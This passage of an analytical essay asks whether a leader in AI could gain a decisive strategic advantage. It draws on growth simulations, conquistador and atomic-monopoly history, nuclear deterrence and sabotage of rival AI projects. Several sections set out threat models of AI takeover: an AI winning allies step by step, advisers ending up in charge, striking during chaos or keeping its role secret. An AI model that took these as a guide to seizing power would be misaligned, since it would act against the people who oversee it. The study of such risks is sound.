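| β | How much use improves AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts | 0 to 1 |

The head starts lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. In each of the eight combinations, 20–24% of the runs converged, meaning the leader's advantage faded over time. In 39–62% of the runs, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. Two economies that start with equal incomes would need growth rates about 26 percentage points apart each year to reach that ratio in 20 years.

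In the remaining runs, the feedback favoured the leader but worked slowly. The leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years, so a growing lead in the model can stay modest for decades. Longer head starts made a 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged.

A 100-fold gap appeared in 2,024 runs. An intelligence explosion was present in 1,942 of these, the hardware loop drove 80, and the development flywheel alone drove 2. The last figure understates the flywheel's importance. A country that keeps expanding its use of AI tends to run short of hardware, and Sytsma then attributes the run to the hardware loop. Sytsma also counts every run with a positive λx as an intelligence explosion, even if λx is tiny and learning from use accounts for most of the gap.

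The percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range assumes an intelligence explosion. The upper limit comes from estimates of how much faster software would improve if AI did the research, combined with the assumptions that half of the improvement counts towards the overall quality of a country's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Different assumptions would change the limit, and therefore the share of the range that assumes an explosion.

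About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx. By that estimate, roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who put the chance of an explosion at 10%, but accepted everything else in the model, would expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time instead of 51%. The ranges for β and ρ are also largely guesses, because there is no historical precedent for measuring them.

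The cause of a lead also affects how easily a follower can stop it. Sytsma simulated a follower acting once the leader's income is five times its own. A moderately strong effort to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its hardware production prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs without an explosion, but in only 6% of those with one. Discouraging other countries from adopting the leader's AI prevented that gap in about 15% and under 1% of runs, respectively.

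The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, although Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. It leaves out trade in goods between the two sides and loss of control over AI. It also assumes that the strength of each feedback stays the same however large the gap becomes. If a large gap made catching up easier, for example because the follower had more to copy, the gap might level off instead of growing without limit.

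In all 4,000 simulation runs, the leader also starts level with or ahead of the follower in AI quality, deployment and hardware. No run therefore starts with one side having better AI and the other using its AI more widely.

### Worse AI, used more widely

One can use Sytsma's equations to work through such a case, though the starting gaps here are invented. Suppose that A's AI is only 61% as good as B's, so x = −0.5. But A deploys its AI so widely that its effective workforce per person, counting people and AI together, is 2.7 times B's, so z = 1. Suppose also that hardware is no obstacle and that neither side has a temporary head start. Only two short equations remain:

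dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

To illustrate the development flywheel, Sytsma sets λx and λz to −0.2, and β and ρ to 0.9. The gap in quality after t years is then

x = 0.25e^(0.7t) − 0.75e^(−1.1t).

A's AI catches up with B's after about 0.6 years. After three years, A's AI is 7.5 times as good as B's, and A's income is nearly 60 times B's. A's lead in deployment shrinks at first because its worse AI discourages use, but lasts long enough for A to improve its AI.

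In Sytsma's example of an intelligence explosion, λx is 0.1, λz is −0.1, and β and ρ are both 0.1. The gap is now

x = −0.073e^(0.141t) − 0.427e^(−0.141t),

which is always negative, so A never overtakes. A's wider use does help it to catch up for about six years, during which B's advantage in quality falls from 0.5 to 0.35. By then, however, B has caught up with A in income. After 12.5 years B is also using AI more widely than A, and after 20 years its AI is 3.5 times as good and its income 5.6 times as high.

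The results differ because a lead in deployment is worth more in the first case than in the second. A wins in the long run if its combined score, x + wz, is positive at the start. Here w = β/(r − λz) is the value of a lead in deployment compared with an equal lead in quality, and r is the rate at which the gaps eventually grow. With the flywheel values, r is 0.7 and w is 1, so A's starting score is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. With the explosion values, r is 0.141 and w is 0.41, so A's starting score is about −0.09.

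During an intelligence explosion, a lead in quality sustains itself, but a lead in deployment helps only while it lasts, and only through what the actor learns from it. When the flywheel drives progress instead, neither lead can sustain itself, and the two are equally valuable.

Even with the explosion values, B wins only narrowly, because A would have won with an effective workforce 3.3 times B's instead of 2.7. In a stronger explosion, with λx at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, w falls to 0.16 and A would need about 22 times B's effective workforce. Wider use can therefore beat better AI during an intelligence explosion, but the stronger the explosion, the larger the lead in deployment it requires.

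A's quick victory with the flywheel values also depends on having enough hardware. Suppose A and B have equal hardware and investment adjusts quickly, with λh, τ and μ at the values in Sytsma's flywheel example (−0.2, 0.5 and 0.1). A can't run all the AI it wants to use, so it learns no more from use than B does. A's lead in deployment disappears in about 1.4 years, and B, which still has the better AI, pulls away.

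If A has a hardware lead as large as its lead in deployment, it still overtakes B after 0.6 years. But it runs short of hardware about a year later, and growth then slows sharply. The logarithm of its lead eventually takes about four and a half years to double, instead of one.

This makes it harder for an actor to win through adoption alone. Chan describes making advanced chips as China's main near-term bottleneck, and American companies have more computing power as well as better models. China's huge electricity supply would help it run more AI than the United States only once it had the chips.

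The flywheel values also favor A more than is realistic. With β at 0.9, having 2.7 times B's effective workforce would by itself make A's AI about 2.5 times as good as B's within a year, if the two started equal. Learning from use is probably weaker than that, because much of what people do with AI is routine and teaches its developers little. An AI that answers millions of questions about refunds may get very good at those without getting better at AI research or military tasks.

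An AI that already runs in banks, ministries and power companies might need less skill to take control than a more capable AI confined to a laboratory, because it has access that the other lacks. However, as Grace pointed out, its copies may serve different people and not act together.

### Economic dominance and the power to coerce

Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage, such as a 100-fold lead in income, "is not a claim about coercive dominance". Whether the leader could use its wealth to control other countries would depend on institutions, deterrence and people's choices. An actor might also gain a decisive strategic advantage through a single weapon before it was much richer than anyone else.

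The American economy is already several hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. A poor country can deter a rich one if it can do enough damage, so the richer country's takeover threshold is high even when the gap in wealth is enormous.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a lead built on AI would probably bring better technology as well as more money. The leader might find ways to locate hidden missiles or shoot them down, which no amount of spending can reliably do today. It could also pay for a lot of trial and error. In Sytsma's example, a leader with 100 times the follower's income spends 10% of that income on hardware, which is ten times the follower's entire annual output. The leader could presumably outspend the follower on weapons by a similar margin.

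Wealth helps more with some kinds of military power than with others. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Mass means large numbers of things such as drones, so it favours whoever can afford the most. Deception can help a poorer army hide what it has. Mission command, in which commanders set goals and let subordinates decide how to reach them, depends more on training and trust than on money.

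Turning wealth into military power also takes time. In Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, and it took longer in runs without one. A country falling behind at that pace would have years to build weapons, look for allies or copy the leader's technology. If it expected all of these to fail, it might attack while it still had a chance.

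## What do past conquests and weapons monopolies show?

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three campaigns of the early 16th century in which small European forces defeated states with far more people and money. Kokotajlo argues that an AI with few resources could take over the world more easily than people often assume.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés asked for an audience with the emperor, took him hostage and ruled through him. He then had to march back to the coast to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. In the summer of 1520 a revolt drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses.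 Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 warriors from peoples who resented Aztec rule, and they beat an army of 80,000 to 300,000. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

Francisco Pizarro reached the vast Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then captured him in an ambush at their meeting and gave orders to the Incas through him. After killing the emperor, Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. The Spanish didn't fully control the region until 1572, and during one rebellion, the rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

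In 1506, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped draw up a plan to seize the main ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. He had carried it out by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

Neither Spain nor Portugal was the strongest power of the day when Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso made their conquests. The Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese built huge land empires, while Europeans in Asia and Africa mostly held small footholds on the coast, according to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*. But Cortés and Pizarro didn't have to fight those empires. In Mexico and Peru they had steel armour, horses and gunpowder, which their opponents lacked. Their conquests are therefore good evidence that a conqueror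 doesn't need the most total power, but poor evidence that one can win with second-best technology. Afonso's campaign is better evidence for the second claim, although Kokotajlo thinks that even he had somewhat better ships, armour and cannons than his opponents.

### Cunning, disease and allies

Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary but not enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He suggests they would have lacked the invaders' cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a hundred years. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The people they attacked had never dealt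 with such invaders and often misjudged them.

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes conquest as a process of getting people to obey. An invader wins one fight, gains allies and uses them in the next, so it never has to be stronger than all its opponents at once. This directly challenges Christiano's calculation, which used a group's share of the world's resources as a rough guide to its power.

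One reader of the talk compared conquest to an epidemic. Once an invader's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest may depend more on the number of people available to conquer than on the size of the advantage. A small difference in capability near that threshold might then decide whether an AI wins everything or nothing. But this requires each conquest to make the next one easier, which seems to stop being true at some point. Another reader roughly estimated that the largest premodern empires levelled off at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split up within a generation.

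The main objection to Kokotajlo's account is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. A reader of the Alignment Forum copy of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* pointed out that smallpox had wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command before Cortés's final attack. In the Inca empire, it had killed the emperor Huayna Capac, his successor and most of the other leaders. Two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war, which had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. The reader also noted that Europeans failed to conquer African states with similar or worse technology until the late 19th century, and attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases.

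Kokotajlo at first accepted a caveat, that a small force can overcome a much larger one "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. The caveat still seems worth keeping, because two of the three conquests took place during an epidemic, and in the third Afonso captured ports rather than an empire. Disease certainly can't explain everything. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, plague played no part in Afonso's success, and an army of 80,000 that lost nine-tenths of its men would still outnumber 500 invaders by 16 to one. But an epidemic can also destroy a state's ability to give orders, which matters more than the number of survivors. For AI, the caveat suggests that a weak actor's best chance might come during a war or a pandemic, when the takeover threshold is unusually low.

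Local allies were at least as important. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Many of the others probably saw the war as their own revolt, with some foreign help. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that local support, and above all Europeans' deference to powerful states, explains European expansion before the Industrial Revolution better than military innovation does. He also argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans controlled the sea in Asia largely by default, because most of the large states there had little interest in fighting or trading on it. Afonso may have succeeded partly because the strongest states near him didn't much want what he took.

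Kokotajlo and Sharman agree that better weapons alone didn't win these wars. It is harder to explain how the Spanish, a 1% minority, ended up ruling their own allies. Part of the answer may be that they initially changed little. They worked through local elites and kept the existing tribute system, so for many people one empire simply replaced another. Kokotajlo imagines a similar outcome with AI, where people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up in charge. Like Google's adviser in Sotala's scenario, the AI would get most of its power from others.

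### The American atomic monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the US monopoly on atomic weapons from the first American test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. The United States also had the world's largest economy, but it did not try to dominate the world or use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

It had very few bombs at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* recounts how Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released official figures for the early stockpile in 1993. The Department of Energy (1993) gives lower numbers than Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*:

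| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official numbers are for the end of each year, so the United States had between 50 and 170 bombs when its monopoly ended. It would also have had trouble delivering them. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* says only a handful of specially adapted B-29 bombers could carry atomic bombs between 1945 and 1948.

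American planners thought that winning a war would still require ordinary fighting, even with the atomic bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that they saw the bomb mainly as a more powerful way to destroy the enemy's industry, as bombers had done in the Second World War. Their first plan for a war with the Soviet Union, in 1946, included preparations for a ground invasion. They also expected that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe.

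The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, examined an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but wouldn't greatly weaken the people's will to fight, and might strengthen it. By the official count, the United States began 1949 with fewer than 70 atomic bombs.

### Why the United States didn't attack

Some people wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, lists the advocates of preventive war whom Quester discusses. They include Winston Churchill; the mathematician John von Neumann; the physicist Leo Szilard; Leslie Groves, the general who had run the atomic bomb project; and, most surprisingly, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell wanted to prevent a later war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He proposed that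 the West first threaten the Soviet Union and go to war only if the Soviets refused to give in, a condition that *Russell and Preventive War* stresses.

Some senior military officers also supported striking first. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs marked. Gentile also describes how General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, lost his post for recommending preventive war in a 1950 interview. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by then.

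Truman rejected preventive war, writing later that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, describes moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important of several possible reasons for American restraint. The diplomat George Kennan had also argued that Stalin was much more patient than Hitler, and that the Soviet system would eventually collapse if other countries kept it from expanding. A president who wanted a war would have needed the Soviet Union to look like the aggressor, but the first open Communist invasion across a dividing line came in Korea in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet atomic test.

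The United States tried to keep its atomic monopoly by peaceful means. It bought up uranium around the world, but the Soviet Union found enough in its own territory and in Czechoslovakia. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would destroy all atomic weapons and the United Nations would control nuclear industry. Sceptics could point out that only the Americans would know from experience how to build a bomb, and that they would probably win a new race if the agreement broke down. Stalin rejected the plan, but if it had worked, the United States might have gained something like the bloodless advantage that Pimpale's definition allows.

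American leaders also didn't know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. War on the Rocks notes that US intelligence gave no warning of the first Soviet nuclear test. An actor with a temporary monopoly may wait for better odds, as in the illustration of the best moment to attack, and find that the monopoly has already ended.

### Was the monopoly ever decisive?

Historians disagree about how close the United States came to using its advantage. According to Blackwell, Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars realised. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) reviews his work. Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind about this, but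 Betts and at least one other reviewer, Jost Dülffer, think he goes a little too far.

That dispute is mostly about whether the Americans were willing to attack. The evidence suggests that an attack probably wouldn't have brought them domination. With a few dozen bombs and few aircraft to carry them, they could have caused terrible destruction but would still have had to defeat the Soviet army. Quester himself thought a preventive war would have fallen far short of permanently solving the problem of nuclear weapons. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have needed to inspect or occupy a huge country for decades, and perhaps to do the same elsewhere.

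The Office of Net Assessment study points out an apparent inconsistency in the usual view, which treats it as obvious both that the United States couldn't exploit its nuclear monopoly and that each side later needed the ability to strike back to deter the other from attacking. If a nuclear monopoly is useless, no one should need protection from it. The size of the stockpile largely resolves this. The Americans had 13 fission bombs at the end of 1947, whereas the later fear was of thousands of warheads, many of them thermonuclear.

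Having enough of a weapon before anyone else does matters more than being the only country that has it. The American nuclear advantage may have been greatest after the monopoly ended. The official US stockpile grew from 170 weapons at the end of 1949 to 841 at the end of 1952, while the Soviet arsenal was still small.

The United States probably didn't have a decisive strategic advantage, so the case is weak evidence that an actor with one would show restraint. It is better evidence that an actor can lead the world in technology, wealth and weapons and still be below the takeover threshold. The same few dozen bombs might have been more useful to the Soviet Union, which already had a large army in the middle of Europe and could have used the bombs to keep American forces away. That would have brought the Soviet Union closer to dominating Europe despite its smaller economy, though it would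 still have struggled to reach the United States.

### Inventors overtaken by better users

The United States built the first atomic bomb despite starting behind Germany and Britain. Germany led in nuclear physics before Hitler came to power, but it never came close to building a bomb. Britain began its programme months before the Manhattan Project, and a British report prompted the American effort, but Britain soon became the junior partner, as Physics Today's *Churchill's Bomb* recounts. The Americans had the money and factories, and their universities, companies and government worked well together on large scientific projects.

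In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that who gains from a military innovation depends mainly on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial requirement depends on the innovation's cost and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational change can include new training, career paths and ideas about how to fight. Rich countries can fairly quickly copy an innovation that needs a lot of money but little reorganisation. If it needs a great deal of reorganisation, established powers may fail to adopt it even when they invented it.

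Britain invented the aircraft carrier but didn't keep its lead. It completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, when it was well ahead of every other country. But the new Royal Air Force took over the navy's aircraft that year, and the navy didn't fully regain control of them until 1939. British admirals mostly expected carriers to support battleships, while Japan and the United States experimented more with using carriers as the main striking force. Japan was arguably the first to use them really well, and it sent six to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The United States had the most shipyards and built far more carriers than Japan could, and it has dominated this form of warfare ever since.

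Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks with fewer tanks than its opponents. Many of the French tanks also had thicker armour and better guns than the German ones. But the Germans concentrated their tanks in armoured divisions, gave them radios and coordinated them with aircraft, while the French spread many of theirs among the infantry. Germany won quick victories over its neighbours this way, but eventually lost to countries that built far more tanks and learned to use them well. Using weapons more skilfully can therefore win a campaign against better equipment, but the war can still be lost if the other side survives long enough to learn.

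Jeffrey Ding applies a related idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve for decades and have uses throughout the economy. The country that spreads such a technology most widely comes out ahead, and for this it needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. In many other accounts of economic leadership, a country rises by dominating an important new industry and collecting the profits before others catch up.

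In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th and early 20th centuries because American companies in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Germany led in chemicals, often treated as the leading sector of the time, but this didn't make it the leading economy. Japan later led the world in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it didn't, partly because American businesses used computers more widely.

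Ding's theory fits Sytsma's flywheel, in which wide use eventually makes up for less capable AI. But the gains from general-purpose technologies took decades to appear, so a rival's better engineering schools wouldn't stop an actor that could take over within months. Ding's cases also concern which country became the richest, not which could subdue the others.

### When numbers beat quality

The recommendations that Burdette co-wrote come from a RAND study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026). It divides warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyberattack against cyberdefence. Its preliminary assessment suggests that the American military may have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI. In Horowitz's terms, the United States can afford the technology but may still fail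 to reorganise.

ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes an example from the study in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones. The reasoning comes from a mathematical model of combat that dates back to the First World War. In the version known as Lanchester's square law, two forces of sizes A and B fire at each other, and each unit destroys enemy units at a rate of a for the first force and b for the second:

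dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² then stays constant throughout the battle, so the first force wins if aA² is larger than bB². A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 300 advanced drones faced the 950 cheap ones, each advanced drone would have to be about ten times as effective as a cheap one for the two sides to be equal. If it were only five times as effective, the swarm would win with about 670 drones left. If both sides spent the same amount, a drone that cost three times as much would need to be nine times as effective for the sides to be equal.

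The law assumes that every drone can find and fire at the enemy all the time, which is unlikely if one side is much better at hiding. It also applies better to hardware than to AI. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so an actor with the best AI could also put it in cheap drones with good enough chips. The calculation favours an actor with more factories over one with better aircraft, but it doesn't show that an actor with worse AI would beat one with better AI.

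By Lanchester's laws, Cortés could not have won with his original 500 men alone. To match 80,000 Aztec warriors, each Spaniard would have had to be 25,600 times as effective as an opponent under the square law, in which fighting strength grows with the square of an army's numbers, or 160 times under the linear law for hand-to-hand fighting. The Spaniards avoided such battles by taking rulers hostage and recruiting other people's armies, and the equations include neither.

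### From regions to the whole world

Kokotajlo says that his cases don't prove anything about AI and that he isn't a historian. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro when he began, but he predicted a third case from the same period and soon found Afonso, which is slight evidence of a real pattern. When someone asked about conquistadors who had failed, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that found little in the Americas and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done so too. Nobody in the discussion had a full count for the rest of the world, so we can't infer from these cases how often such attempts succeed.

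The histories may also make the winners look more calculating than they were. Jervis doubts some of Trachtenberg's reconstructions because leaders often improvise, respond to the pressures of the moment and follow contradictory policies. Cortés, who lost the capital after capturing its ruler, may have owed a good deal to luck.

The larger problem is that none of these actors came to dominate the world. Each conqueror could take one region while the rest of the world was unaware or unconcerned. Pizarro attacked the Incas 11 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan and began as Cortés had, by kidnapping the emperor, yet they were unprepared for it. If an AI seized control of one country today, every other government would notice within hours. Its later victims would know far more about it than the Incas knew about Pizarro, unless it moved everywhere at once or kept its role secret.

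The comparison also rests on assumptions about AI. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* names two that may be wrong: that people fail to give AIs the right goals, and that several AIs compete for power.

AI also differs from carriers and tanks because it might supply the skill needed to use it. A government could ask a very capable AI to plan a campaign, rewrite its training manuals and find the weak points in its organisation. The actor with the best AI might then also become the best at using it, which would make it harder for better users to overtake inventors as they have in the past.

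Knowledge was only part of the problem. Britain had plenty of officers who understood naval aviation, but they lost arguments about budgets and who should command the aircraft. A general who distrusts good advice from a colleague may distrust it from an AI too. Outdated ideas and rival departments would hinder an AI acting on its own much less than they would hinder a government. But the AI would have no army until it built one or persuaded other people to lend it theirs, as Cortés did.

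## Can rivals stop the first actor able to dominate?

The people Cortés and Pizarro attacked couldn't strike back at Spain, sabotage its shipyards or copy its ships. Rivals of the leader in AI may be able to do the modern equivalents, and they can also join forces against it. By definition, nobody can stop an actor that already has a decisive strategic advantage, so these checks work by raising the takeover threshold or by keeping the leader below it. A leader that overlooks one of them may attack, wrongly expecting to win.

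### Disarming a nuclear power

A country that can still destroy its attacker's cities after losing a war is very dangerous to conquer. In a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an attacker could take away a country's second strike: destroy all its nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down the missiles it fires back.

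Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might detect them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites. But a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single one could lose most of its cities.

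Russia and China also carry missiles on lorries, which they can hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI could search satellite images for the lorries much faster than people can. The two countries could respond without good AI, by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

Hacking seems the most plausible way for AI to disrupt launch orders, but it might only delay them. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to be gone. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

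Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 110 is 33%. To have a 99% chance overall, it would need a chance of about 99.99% against each target. The attacker's odds improve if the same sensors reliably find every target, but then a decoy that fools those sensors could save much of the arsenal.

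The attacker couldn't measure these odds in advance either. It can test a missile or a sensor, but not a simultaneous strike on every submarine and launcher. Trying out malware on a real command network might look like the start of a war. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI might build better simulations of a disarming strike, but nobody would have real data to check them against. He adds that no AI can predict a choice a general makes by tossing a coin in private, so a defender could make some of its moves at random.

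Experts disagree about how close to perfect a strike must be. Many academics think destroying 90% of Russia's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could devastate the United States. But American policymakers have long assumed that limiting the damage is worthwhile, and that losing two cities is much better than losing 20.

### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

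Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that second-strike forces will survive. Pimpale thinks that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors. More accurate missiles could also use much smaller warheads, which might cut deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to order one.

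Much of the argument depends on what each side must spend to counter the other's weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would win.

But that is a hundredfold reduction. Pimpale predicts a tenfold one, which would make the missile and the interceptor cost the same, and cheap decoys could then give the advantage back to the attacker. Even the tenfold reduction looks ambitious. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, research and administration make up 50% to 70% of spending, so total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three if AI did all of that work for free. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and manufacturing, where Pimpale also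 expects large reductions.

A very rich leader might not need a favourable price. With 100 times the follower's income, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, it could spend $10 for each $1 the follower spent, and the share of its income it used would still be only a tenth of the follower's. The gap in AI also matters, because a follower with nearly equal AI could make its own missiles and decoys more cheaply.

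Time may be the rivals' main problem. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and have years to respond, but they might not notice if the leader got much better at analysing the data it already collected. The US Navy gained a similar advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it became good at tracking Soviet submarines, although never good enough for a disarming strike. A fast takeoff could give the leader a bigger opportunity of this kind, but its armed forces would still need time to plan and rehearse an attack, however quickly the AI improved.

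### A veto for weaker states

As long as its nuclear second strike survives, a country with poor AI can refuse to submit to one with the best, much as North Korea resists far richer countries today. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker, and a government fighting for its survival will often care more than one seeking supremacy.

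The veto covers only what a government would risk nuclear war to protect. Fearon thinks AI could help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed owner considers marginal. If a foreign AI persuaded voters to elect an obedient government, there would be no attack to retaliate against. The leading actor might also dominate every country without nuclear weapons and leave the others alone, which would give it enormous power but not complete world domination.

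A veto can give its holder time, though it doesn't bring the holder any closer to ruling the world. A country with the second-best AI and a secure nuclear second strike could reject the leader's demands and keep improving its own AI until it overtook the leader. The owner of a large arsenal also has one fewer arsenal to overcome than a non-nuclear country with better AI, because it doesn't have to defeat its own.

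### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals can try to stop the leader before it is ready to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country trying to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals have reason to act whether or not they expect the country to keep control of a superintelligent AI, because the country could use the AI to subdue them, and losing control of it would endanger everyone.

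Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. It starts with spying on AI developers, then secret sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think such attacks are much easier to carry out than to prevent. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

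On this account, having the best AI makes an actor the main target. A country years behind could stop the leader if it had good spies and enough missiles, though doing so wouldn't make that country dominant. The leader can also use sabotage. If the best AI is also the best at hacking, the leader may be better at holding its rivals back than they are at stopping it.

The threat works only if rivals know roughly how far the leader has got, have a way to stop it, and accept the danger of doing so. The leader must also believe all this beforehand, because a threat it doesn't expect can't deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to make clear how each side would escalate. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, keeping advanced chips away from rogue actors, and allowing inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

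In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this kind of deterrence might buy time but doubt that it could last. Researchers can improve algorithms and chips without a single giant data centre, and it may eventually be possible to surpass today's best AI without one. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers, and they may stop working once a project has enough AIs finding and repairing its security flaws. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat. A country that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous AI at some site might fire on the site and start a nuclear war.

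If takeoff lasts years, rivals will have many chances to notice the project and damage it. But an intelligence explosion that lasts weeks and runs on computers the leader already owns might look like ordinary use to outsiders until it was too late to stop.

### Stolen models and fast followers

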